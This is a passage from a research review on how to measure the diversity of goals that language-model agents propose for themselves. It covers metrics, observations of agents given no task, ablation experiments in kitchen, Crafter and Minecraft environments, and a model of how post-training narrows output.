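Probably the most common embedding-based score is the mean distance between all pairs,

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity. Friedman and Dieng point out that this mean becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If any two different goals are at distance 1, it equals the chance that two proposals differ, which is 0.999 for generator A and 0.975 for B. A fivefold difference in effective number has almost disappeared.

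The mean distance between goals can also be higher when a list contains duplicates, as *Measuring Diversity* (2024) shows. If four goals are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the mean distance between pairs is 0.56. If two goals are at 0 and two are at 1, the mean rises to 0.67, although the list now contains only two distinct goals.

Su and colleagues advise against using the mean pairwise distance. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, the balance between topics or the number of broader subject areas, and checked whether each score ranked the collections correctly. On average, the mean pairwise distance correlated with the true order only about half as well as it did on simulated data. Several other scores did better, including the Vendi score. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to all the others are distributed,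 did best overall, but it grows with the number of items and so can't compare archives of different sizes. Goals for a single kitchen are much closer in meaning than sentences from different Wikipedia topics, so this ranking of the scores may not hold for them.

A second kind of distance score uses only the closest other goal:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\neq i} d_{ij}.$$

The mean distance from each goal to its nearest neighbour is the average of Lehman and Stanley's novelty score, computed with a single neighbour. It is sensitive to near-copies, sometimes too sensitive, because adding one exact copy of every goal reduces it to zero even though the variety stays the same. It also tends to fall as a list grows, since new goals have to fit between old ones. A large distance does not make a goal good, since a nonsensical goal such as "Open the parsley" may well be far from everything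 else in the archive.

The table compares the two generators on the measures so far. For the two distance scores, any two different goals are at distance 1.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals (Hill number, order 0) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected distinct goals in 500 draws | 394 | 231 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 1,000 | 199 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 1,000 | 40 |
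| Mean distance between pairs | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour in 500 draws | 0.61 | 0.39 |

All embedding scores depend on the embedding model. When Su and colleagues switched models, mean pairwise distance went from detecting balance poorly to detecting it well. The choice matters even more if the generator used the same model to search for variety. One of the comparison systems in *ACES* spread its puzzles across the space of one embedding model. It scored well on diversity measured with that model, but lost much of its advantage when the researchers used another model or counted skill combinations. ACES spread its puzzles over skill combinations instead, and they remained more diverse under both embedding models, although it had used neither.

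### Cells on a map

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) embedded each task's description and code, then used principal component analysis to project the embeddings onto the two directions in which they vary most. They divided the resulting plane into a grid and measured diversity as the number of cells that contained at least one task.

The grid has only two dimensions, so tasks that differ only in a third land in the same cell, and an archive could expand a great deal without filling any new cells. Conversely, two nearly identical tasks on either side of a grid line fill two cells. The size of the cells is arbitrary, though Faldor and colleagues got the same ranking of systems with other sizes. They set the edges of the grid by the most extreme tasks from all the systems together, so one very strange task from one system would stretch the grid and push every other system's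 tasks into fewer cells.

### Running totals

Embeddings don't show whether an agent can do anything with a goal. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced a measure that takes this into account. The system evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers that learn to cross them, and the measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). An obstacle course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker eventually solved it.

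The original POET could vary only a few features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and its ANNECS curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version can generate terrain of almost any shape, and its curve was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses that took the walkers longer to learn. The slope of the curve thus depends on both how fast the learner improves and how many new ideas the system generates, so a flat curve could mean that either the improvement or the new ideas had stopped.

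Despite its name, ANNECS does not directly test for novelty. A series of stumps, each slightly higher than the last, would keep raising the count as long as the walkers could get over them. Faldor and colleagues therefore added a third condition in a variant called ANNECS-OMNI, which counts a task only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with earlier ones.

*Enhanced POET* also judges whether two courses differ by running all the walkers on both and comparing the rankings, without comparing the courses' descriptions. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground but first among high stumps, so the two courses count as different. Paraphrases could not inflate a measure like this, because "fry a potato" and "cook some potato in a pan" would rank any set of agents identically if the success checks agreed. But such a measure needs many agents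 and trials, and two very different goals would look the same if they required the same skill.

In a growing archive, ANNECS, the count of distinct goals and the number of filled cells can only go up, so they can rise even as new proposals become less novel. After 500 draws, for example, Generator A has produced 394 distinct goals, and its next goal has a 61% chance of being new. After 2,000 draws, it has produced about 865 distinct goals, but the chance that the next one is new has fallen to 14%. The slope of the curve, or a score that compares only recent proposals with the archive, would show the decline much sooner than the total does.

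### Evidence of familiarity

None of these scores can show whether goals are familiar, because they compare goals only with others from the same system or, at most, from a few other systems. A thousand different household chores could get a high Vendi score even if every one appeared on thousands of web pages. Measuring familiarity requires an outside reference set, such as the model's training data or a collection of goals that people have written. One could then calculate the distance from each proposed goal to its nearest neighbour in that set. The result also needs a baseline, such as the distance between one person's goals and everyone else's.

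In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) directly compared tasks proposed by people and by a language model. They gave 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to invent tasks to pass the time. They gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without a psychological profile of one of the participants. With the profiles, 74% of the model's tasks were mental or artistic activities. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of the human tasks but 5% of the model's. When the room contained another person, 58% of the human tasks involved more than one player, compared with 24% of the model's.

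The model's goals in this experiment covered a narrower range of themes than people's goals, yet human raters found them more novel. Goals that seem novel to people may still be common in the training data. For example, tasks involving kalimba music made up 1% of the human answers and 11% of the model's. A rater who seldom thinks of playing a kalimba might find such a task original even if the training data contained many like it. Researchers studying familiarity therefore need to specify whether they mean familiar to people or common in the training data.

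Another possible reference set is the collection of playful goals that people invented for *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024). The researchers translated each goal into a short program that scores an attempt, so one could compare goals by what they require instead of by their wording. They also used the collection to build a goal generator based on program synthesis. Evaluators could not tell the generated goals from human ones when the generated goals came from regions of the program space that human goals occupied.

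Comparisons with existing tasks are rare, but *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Three expert reviewers judged 47 tasks that a language model had invented and 49 from standard benchmarks. They rated 68.9% of the invented tasks as outside the range of standard benchmarks. They also rated 10.2% of the benchmark tasks this way, which gives a baseline for how often reviewers see a standard task as unusual. But benchmarks are a tiny part of a model's training data, so a task can be unlike any benchmark and still be common online.

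Most studies do less than this. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods for checking whether environments are correct are well established, but that the evaluation of their diversity remains under-researched. Colas and colleagues wrote a reference list of 69 kitchen goals, but used it to test whether the agent could achieve what people might want. They did not measure how many of the agent's other goals people would also have thought of. Faldor and colleagues say they can't rule out that their system reproduces environments from its training data. Their evidence against this is an online search for the same environments, which found none.

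## Observations of agents free to choose their own tasks

The most direct way to learn what goals a language model proposes is to give it no task and record what it chooses. Several groups have done this since 2025, in runs lasting from a few dozen steps to months. Their reports are good evidence of what such agents do but weaker evidence of why they do it, because the researchers rarely varied one factor at a time.

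### A small model in a folder of files

Nachkov and colleagues built their agent from Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with about four billion parameters. The agent could list, read and write files and run code, and it worked in the folder that held its own source code. In each run it proposed a task, then repeatedly planned, wrote code and read the output until it had finished. The full record of a run disappeared when the run ended, but the agent could save notes in a long-term memory file.

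Over multiple runs without human input, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. It solved its own tasks very well. Such tasks are common exercises in beginners' programming courses, and none of them relates to the files in the folder.

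Nachkov and colleagues attribute the list to training data, in which these tasks are common, but they did not count how often the tasks appear there or otherwise test the explanation. Other explanations fit about as well. For example, an agent whose only tools are files and a code interpreter will probably propose small programs whatever its training data contains. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. The agent looked through the folder only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

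The study covers one small model and gives neither the number of runs nor a diversity score, so the list illustrates how narrow such agents can be but can't be used to estimate how narrow they are in general. One could test the training-data explanation on a model whose training data is public, by checking whether the tasks it proposes most often are also the most common ones in that data. Testing whether post-training is the cause would require comparing a base model with the assistant made from it.

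### Forgetting as a cause of repetition

The agent repeated some tasks simply because its memory file did not show that it had already done them. It chose what to write in the file, and sometimes it left out a finished task or recorded the result but not the task. On the next run, it proposed the task again. Because the weights never changed, the new proposal was in effect another draw from the same distribution.

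In a simplified model, an agent never proposes a task that its memory lists as done, but it records each completion only with probability $r$. It repeats a favourite task until it records it, which takes $1/r$ completions on average. An agent that records half of its completions would do each favourite task twice on average, and one that records a fifth would do each five times.

Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the agent to store each task together with the action and outcome. When a person asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next proposal but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off. Neither observation is quantified, and neither is a controlled test of an archive.

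An agent that keeps a record of its past goals can avoid repeating them and still keep choosing the same kind of goal. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave AI coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost everything except its files. Each hour for 25 consecutive hours, one agent read its list of past figures, thought of a shape that was not on it, and laid that shape out in cubes. The shapes included a spiral, an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat, but all of them were patterns on the ground.

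The same agent's notes also kept it from exploring part of the island. It wrongly concluded that jumping barely lifted it, marked this as "verified", and added advice not to waste time on climbing. In 30 hours it never got onto a raised platform, although the other twelve agents in the experiment all recorded how to jump onto one.

Remembering a failure can also narrow an agent's goals, even when the memory is accurate. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposed its own research hypotheses. It became cautious after its first bold idea failed, and the researchers believe it would have stayed cautious without outside prompting.

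### Six larger models with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time as agents, three times each. The system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note that became the input to the next. The agent could also store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations.

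Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs ("systematic production"), the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent started with the behaviour of ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent trails, analysed its stability, and wrote a simulation that it could not run. In four runs ("methodological self-inquiry"), the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong. In the remaining seven ("recursive conceptualization"), the agent philosophised about its own nature. One Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems to theories of consciousness.

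| Model | Temperature | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each followed one pattern in all three of its runs. Randomly shuffling the 18 pattern labels among the runs would give three or more models three matching labels only about 1% of the time. The link between model and pattern is therefore probably real in this setting, although Szeider derived the patterns from the same runs he then sorted into them.

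The low temperature may explain much of the result. At temperatures this low, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so three runs from the same prompt should begin in much the same way. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at zero and still produced all three patterns. But these runs don't show whether GPT-5 would still build projects every time at a temperature of 1.

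The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. Beyond that, it covered almost nothing except the agent's cycles and memory. The agents had no files, web access or code interpreter, so their own situation was the most readily available subject. The operator may also have suggested topics. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, it learned that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free, and it then chose emergence as its first topic. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which never followed the production pattern, wrote to the operator most often.

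Ten cycles are also too few to show whether an agent repeats itself. Most of the runs Szeider describes in detail follow a single line of work from beginning to end, so there was little chance to see whether a second project would resemble the first.

### Whether a shared theme is collapse

How much Szeider's runs converge depends on what counts as the same goal. The effective number at order 1 is 2.9 when the 18 runs are sorted into three patterns of 7, 4 and 7 runs, and 18 when each run's project is its own category.

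The pattern names also describe different kinds of similarity. "Systematic production" is a way of working that can apply to any subject. One GPT-5 agent refined a designed artifact over several versions, and another built a personal knowledge-management system. An agent that learned from these two projects would practise different things in each, so calling them collapsed just because both were projects would be misleading. "Recursive conceptualization" is instead defined by its subject. The three Opus 4.1 agents did different things, and one of them experimented with forgetting, but all three took themselves as the subject. This is a better example of convergence, because the three runs together covered few subjects that a single run did not.

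A shared theme matters for an agent that is supposed to learn widely to the extent that it keeps whole areas out of every run. It matters to a human observer who wants surprises even before it does that, because someone who had read two of the Opus runs could probably have guessed the topic of the third, though not how it would go.

### Newer models and larger studies

Models also differ widely at more ordinary settings. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed ten mostly small or older models in folders of realistic records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals, and ran them at a temperature of 0.7 for up to 50 turns. Of the 1,800 runs with an open-ended prompt, such as "Do what you want," only 18.7% produced a file or a self-chosen task. The rate ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B. The models ranked in a similar order in an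 almost empty folder, with a correlation of 0.79. Such stable habits are evidently not just a product of near-zero temperature, although this study measured how much the agents produced, not which of Szeider's patterns they followed.

Most agents in the study never settled on a goal, which is a different problem from the one with the calculators. Across all runs, including those with an assigned task, agents used 27% of their turns to reread files. Of the 305 open-ended runs that left a file, 37% left only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file or text with no name or number from the records.

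Yet the agents could find more specific goals. Agents based on nine of the models mentioned at least one real problem in the records, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, in 72% of open-ended runs, but worked on one in only 4.3%. Adopting a goal was a bigger obstacle than thinking of one. Some agents may have been waiting for a person to instruct them. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

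A comparison with people also suggests convergence. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue in a cognitive science experiment (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*). People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and separate instances of the same model behaved much alike. Giving the models personas or having them reason step by step helped only a little.

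Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes similar observations of two copies of a model talking freely to each other. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the card's section about these conversations, gives figures for 200 conversations per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35%), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%). The most common topic changed between generations, but each model's conversations still favoured one. Conversation topics are not goals, since there is nothing to achieve or check, but the figures suggest that Szeider's prompt was not the only reason the Claude agents in his runs turned inward.

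*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that were free to rewrite their own system prompts. The models mostly restated values they already had instead of pursuing open-ended improvement. The lack of a task can't fully explain this, because language about values and identity was slightly more common in the final prompts of models that were instructed to improve.

The clearest exception is the island experiment. Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, for 30 hours each. The agents stacked towers, spelled words, laid out constellations, bowled with a rock, and used a ring as a basketball hoop. They also diverged from one another despite identical starting conditions. Eight reached the island's highest point, and only four built a tower of ten or more cubes. The variety doesn't seem to depend on the prompt's description of the agent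 as curious and easily bored, since five more agents without that description took up a similar range of activities.

Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 did not show this variety and did far less on the same island. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. Cloos and colleagues changed the coding software along with the model, so either could explain the difference.

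Many of the Opus agents' goals were also familiar, such as hearts, bowling and a Christmas tree, but others depended on the island itself. Six agents discovered that an object thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's designers had not known.

### Agents that run for months in public

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned tasks. One wrote essays and a small game, another composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third made animations out of text characters. They embedded the agents' self-directed output and measured how cleanly it separated by agent, to see whether the agents were becoming distinct. Separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. Separation in the agents' chat with one another stayed near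 zero.

Agents can become easier to tell apart without any one agent's goals becoming more varied. An agent that composed the same tune every time, for example, would be easy to distinguish from the others. The six agents also ran on four different models, and the researchers changed the prompts and software during the study. One change removed an instruction that the agent had "no independent goals". Self-initiated activity rose steeply afterwards, so much of the earlier inactivity may have come from agents following that instruction.

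The AI Village, a public project by the research initiative AI Digest, has run for longer. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals set by people and choose their own every few weeks. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) calls the choices in one October week "wildly diverse", from generative art to news digests. But the agents also spent much of that week struggling with supposed bugs that were mostly their own mistakes. They had documented such bugs at length in an earlier free week (AI Digest, *Pursue whatever you'd like to*), and AI Digest (2025) reports that they began a free week in December the same way. They moved on to building dashboards and other tools only after an organiser pointed out the error.

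This looks like a shared theme that recurred for months, but it is hard to separate from the agents' circumstances. Just before the October week, the organisers asked the agents to help each other with recurring problems in the Village. The agents also work together, so they can all take up one agent's complaint as a project, and ten agents with the same goal may count as only one observation.

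## Ablation experiments with fixed goal generators

An ablation experiment can separate a model's habits from the effects of its surroundings. Researchers remove or replace one component of a system and run it again, so any difference should come from that component. Colas and colleagues did this in 2023 with their text-game agent, LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent). LMA3 used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the results may not carry over to them.

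### How LMA3 finds goals

LMA3 uses the language model as a goal generator, a relabeler, and a reward model. After each episode, the relabeler reads a record of the episode and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them. If the agent set out to fry a potato and opened the fridge on the way, "open the fridge" can become a goal too. The reward model, whose false positive and false negative rates are both 9%, then checks each description.

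The kitchen starts in the same state every time, so the LMA3 agent just stores the shortest sequence of commands that has achieved each goal and replays it when needed.

For the first 4,000 of the 10,000 episodes, the agent picks its goals at random from the relabeler's descriptions. After that, the goal generator proposes them. Each prompt to the generator contains the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. The generator must propose a "new, interesting, or creative" goal and break it down into two to four goals from that list. The agent replays the matching command sequences, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then tries random commands, favoring rare ones. These can lead to outcomes the generator did not propose, which the relabeler may then add to the stock of goals.

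### What each component contributed

Colas and colleagues ran the full system, three reduced versions and a baseline with 69 handwritten goals, five times each. The table's last column gives the share of these goals for which the agent had a working command sequence at the end of training.

| Version | Diversity of achieved goals | Handwritten goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3, with abstract examples for the relabeler | Highest, about 9,000 distinct descriptions | 98% |
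| Simple examples for the relabeler | Lower | 99% |
| Simple examples, no goal generator | Slightly lower still | 98% |
| Simple examples, no step-by-step reasoning | Much lower | 96% |
| Handwritten goals only | At most 69 goals | 100% |

The goal generator increased diversity only slightly. This may be partly because the scores, including the Hill numbers, measure the diversity of the relabeler's descriptions of what the agent achieved, not of the goals the generator proposed. A generator that kept proposing one goal could still score well if the random commands led to varied unintended results. The generator does seem to have helped with long tasks. All five LMA3 runs that completed a many-step recipe from the kitchen's cookbook used the generator.

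The human-written example goals in the relabeler's prompt had a larger and lasting effect. In the simple version, each of the 11 examples describes a single action, such as "roast a white onion". In the full version, they are more abstract, such as "use the oven for the second time". With the abstract examples, the agent collected more distinct goals, and each run found more goals that no other run had found.

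Some of this gain probably comes from more varied descriptions of the same behaviour. If ten simple things happen in an episode, there are 45 ways to pair them, so a relabeler that joins goals with "and" can produce many more descriptions. The descriptions did contain more of these combinations. The agent did not get better at the handwritten goals, though it could already do nearly all of them.

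Diversity fell sharply when the model no longer reasoned step by step before answering. Colas and colleagues removed this reasoning from all three prompts at once, so the loss could have come from duller proposals, duller descriptions or worse checking.

### A narrow kitchen or a narrow generator

The goals themselves are the clearest sign of the generator's narrowness. Colas and colleagues report that its complex goals all involved preparing a recipe, and differed only in the ingredients or in properties such as "vegetarian" or "colorful". "All" is a slight exaggeration, since one of their three printed examples is to rearrange an apple and a potato in the cupboard. They give no count. The recipes made use of the kitchen, so they were not generic, but they were familiar and much alike.

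Colas and colleagues attribute the tendency towards food goals to the environment, since CookingWorld is a kitchen with ingredients and appliances. This is plausible, and most of the 69 goals they wrote themselves also involve cutting, cooking or eating something. But they did not test the explanation, and their own results suggest that it is incomplete. In the same kitchen, the relabeler described goals such as "waste food" and "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher", using the same model as the generator at the same fairly high temperature of 0.9. The model could therefore produce other kinds of goals in this kitchen, at least when it was describing events rather than inventing goals.

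A rough count supports this. The generator can combine up to four achieved goals, which is enough to pick up two objects and put each one somewhere. The seven ingredients form 21 pairs. If each ingredient in a pair can go in any of five places (the fridge, the dishwasher, the cupboard, the counter or a dining chair), there are 21 × 25 = 525 goals of this kind alone. Few of them are interesting, but they show that goals in the kitchen don't all have to be recipes.

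The prompt may also have contributed, because the generator had to build each goal from the list of achieved goals. If most of those were about food, a recipe was the obvious way to combine them. The generator did not copy recipes from the prompt's two worked examples, which are washing dishes and lighting a fire.

To separate these explanations, one could give the same kitchen and list of achieved goals to a language model, a group of people and a program that joins goals at random, and have each propose 100 goals. After a feasibility check, raters who don't know where each goal came from would sort the goals into kinds, such as recipes, tidying and games. The kitchen would be the likely cause if people also proposed almost nothing but recipes, whereas the language model would be the likely cause if people proposed many other feasible goals. The random program would show how many recipes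 to expect from the list alone. With 100 goals from each source, true recipe shares of 95% and 70% would have standard errors of about 2 and 5 percentage points, so a difference that large would be detectable.

A second experiment would use the same model but rename everything in the kitchen, leaving the rules of the world unchanged, so that "fry the potato" became "glaze the tile". This would be cleaner than adding a garage and a garden, which would also change the number of objects. If the model still proposed to cut, heat and serve things under their new names, the rules of the world would be responsible for its choice of goals. If it instead proposed whatever people usually do with tiles, the associations it learned in training would be responsible.

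Neither experiment would be expensive. With the prompt lengths and 2023 prices that Colas and colleagues report, 1,000 proposals would cost about $8.

In Lu and colleagues' study of living-room tasks, which resembles the first experiment, GPT-4o covered a narrower range of themes than people did. This result favours the explanation that the generator is narrow, at least for that model and that room, although the tasks did not have to work in a simulator.

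### Unguided changes to an online shop

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also compared two ways of generating ideas from the same starting point, but the ideas were changes to an environment, not goals. Its system, ProEvolve, starts with a simulated online shop that has 51 tools (functions an agent can call). A language model then extends the shop, for example with a buy-now-pay-later scheme. It plans each change on a graph of the kinds of data and the tools that lead from one to another before writing the code. In the baseline, the same coding agent had the same shop and computing budget but received only a loose description such as "add a capability". Each method ran 50 times.

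The unguided changes were less varied than the graph-guided ones. For entities (the kinds of thing the shop keeps data on, such as orders), the unique ratio was 0.336 for unguided changes and 0.606 for graph-guided ones. For tools, it was 0.394 and 0.645.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The unguided agent added 21.0 new tools per run and the guided agent 10.8, and a longer list leaves more room for repeats. If the ratio is the number of distinct tools divided by the number of tools added, the unguided runs produced more distinct tools, about 414 against 348. The entropies for entities are also nearly equal, at 6.10 and 6.18 bits, which correspond to effective numbers of about 69 and 73 entities.

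The overlap between runs is stronger evidence. On average, two unguided runs shared 13% of their combined tools, compared with 2.4% for two guided runs. If both methods picked tools at random from the same pool, adding twice as many tools would roughly double the overlap, but the actual difference is more than fivefold. So the unguided runs do seem to have converged more on the same ideas.

Both methods started from the same shop, so a narrow world can't explain this difference. The result shows that the way a model is prompted can make its ideas narrower than the world requires, which could also have happened in the kitchen. But it is only indirect evidence about goals, because a new tool makes goals possible but isn't a goal itself. A model can also add almost anything to a shop, whereas a goal in the kitchen has to use what is already there.

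### Fixed generators in Crafter and Minecraft

If the kitchen environment caused the lack of diversity, a fixed generator should propose more varied goals in a richer environment such as Crafter. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Crafter's 22 achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, from collecting wood to mining diamonds.

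In Crafter, the Codex model that Du and colleagues used made only 51 different suggestions. Just 15 of these were good, meaning sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. Seven of the 15 were already in the prompt as examples, so the model contributed only eight good goals of its own. It never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone and therefore to do anything that requires stone. Du and colleagues say that such errors often occur because the model lacks knowledge of the particular game. The model suggested a narrow range of goals even though the game offered more, but the prompt probably contributed to this, since it supplied almost half of the good goals.

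The variety of the agent's behaviour also depended on the reward rule. Du and colleagues normally rewarded each goal only once per episode. When they dropped this rule, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals, although the generator had not changed. Repetitive behaviour therefore does not prove that the generator's goals lack variety.

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reports a later test in Crafter, in which a model proposed five goals at a time. Agents did better with goals from GPT-4 than with goals from GPT-3.5. The test measured performance in the game, which can improve without the goals becoming more varied.

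Minecraft is much larger than Crafter, but Voyager's prompt excludes a lot of it. GPT-4 is told to propose short tasks, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and not to propose building, placing, planting or trading. Voyager had no visual input, so it could not reliably check whether these excluded tasks had been completed. We therefore can't tell from the absence of building projects whether GPT-4 would have proposed them if allowed. *VoyagerVision* (2025) added visual input, which made building tasks possible in the same game.

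Wang and colleagues measured how many kinds of item Voyager found, not how varied its goals were. Their random sequence of tasks drew evenly from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. These goals were very diverse by construction, yet the agent found far fewer items than it did with goals from GPT-4. The handmade sequence also did worse than GPT-4, but it consisted of only ten steps towards mining a diamond, so it was a weak test of the variety of human-written goals.

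Wang and colleagues also list the items from each of Voyager's three runs, which gives some idea of how far the runs converged. The runs found 63, 58 and 67 items, with 105 different items overall. That total would have been about 63 if the runs had been identical and 188 if they had had nothing in common. Thirty items appeared in every run, including a full set of iron armour, an iron sword, an iron pickaxe and a furnace. Another 52 appeared in only one run, and many of these depended on the landscape. The run that crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle found cactus and bamboo, the one on snowy plains found snowballs, and the one that reached the ocean found kelp.

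GPT-4 seems to have guided the agent through much the same equipment upgrades each time, with a good part of the variety coming from the landscape. That would fit Voyager's low sampling temperature and an instruction to upgrade equipment. However, the item lists are only a rough guide to the goals, because an agent can pick up items it was not looking for.

Other work on goal generation has focused on whether goals suit the learner. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write goals as code, using estimates of their difficulty. In preliminary experiments, more of these goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), an agent learns to predict which goals it will make progress on and prioritizes them. A generator could do well on learnability or learning progress without proposing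 diverse goals, for example by proposing only potato recipes, each slightly harder than the last.

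## Experiments on whether post-training causes the narrowing

LMA3 and Voyager used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to propose goals. Both models had gone through post-training, so neither experiment can show whether a base model would have proposed more varied goals. Several studies compare base models with the assistants built from them, but mostly on stories, jokes and other short texts. They give good evidence that post-training often makes such texts less varied, but offer different explanations for why.

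### Typicality bias

One possible cause of the narrowing is bias in the people who rate answers. In preference training, raters compare or score answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their judgements, then adjusts the language model to earn a high predicted reward. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have often seen and to trust what is easy to read.

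They write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

The first term is the answer's true quality. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability the base model gives the answer, used as a proxy for how typical the answer is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt.

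Preference training commonly looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the base model. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, shows that $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer at the optimum. Rearranging gives

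$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The last step is to insert the biased reward. Since $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the noise term cancels because it is the same for all answers,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

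Any positive bias makes the exponent $\gamma$ larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

Suppose a base model in the kitchen proposes "fry a potato" with probability 0.5, "put the knife in the drawer" with 0.3 and "hide the parsley in the oven" with 0.2, and all three are equally good. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of goals at order 1 falls from 2.80 to 2.35.

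The three goals stay in the same order, and none disappears. On this account, post-training makes the base model's most common goals even more common but does not add new ones to that group.

Under the formula, preference training can also narrow the range of goals when raters have no bias. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of one goal over another by $e$, or about 2.7, if its true reward is just 0.1 higher. A loss of variety after preference training therefore does not by itself show that the raters were biased.

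### Evidence that raters prefer typical text

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. Each standard deviation of extra log-probability multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 under one model and 1.47 under the other. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07.

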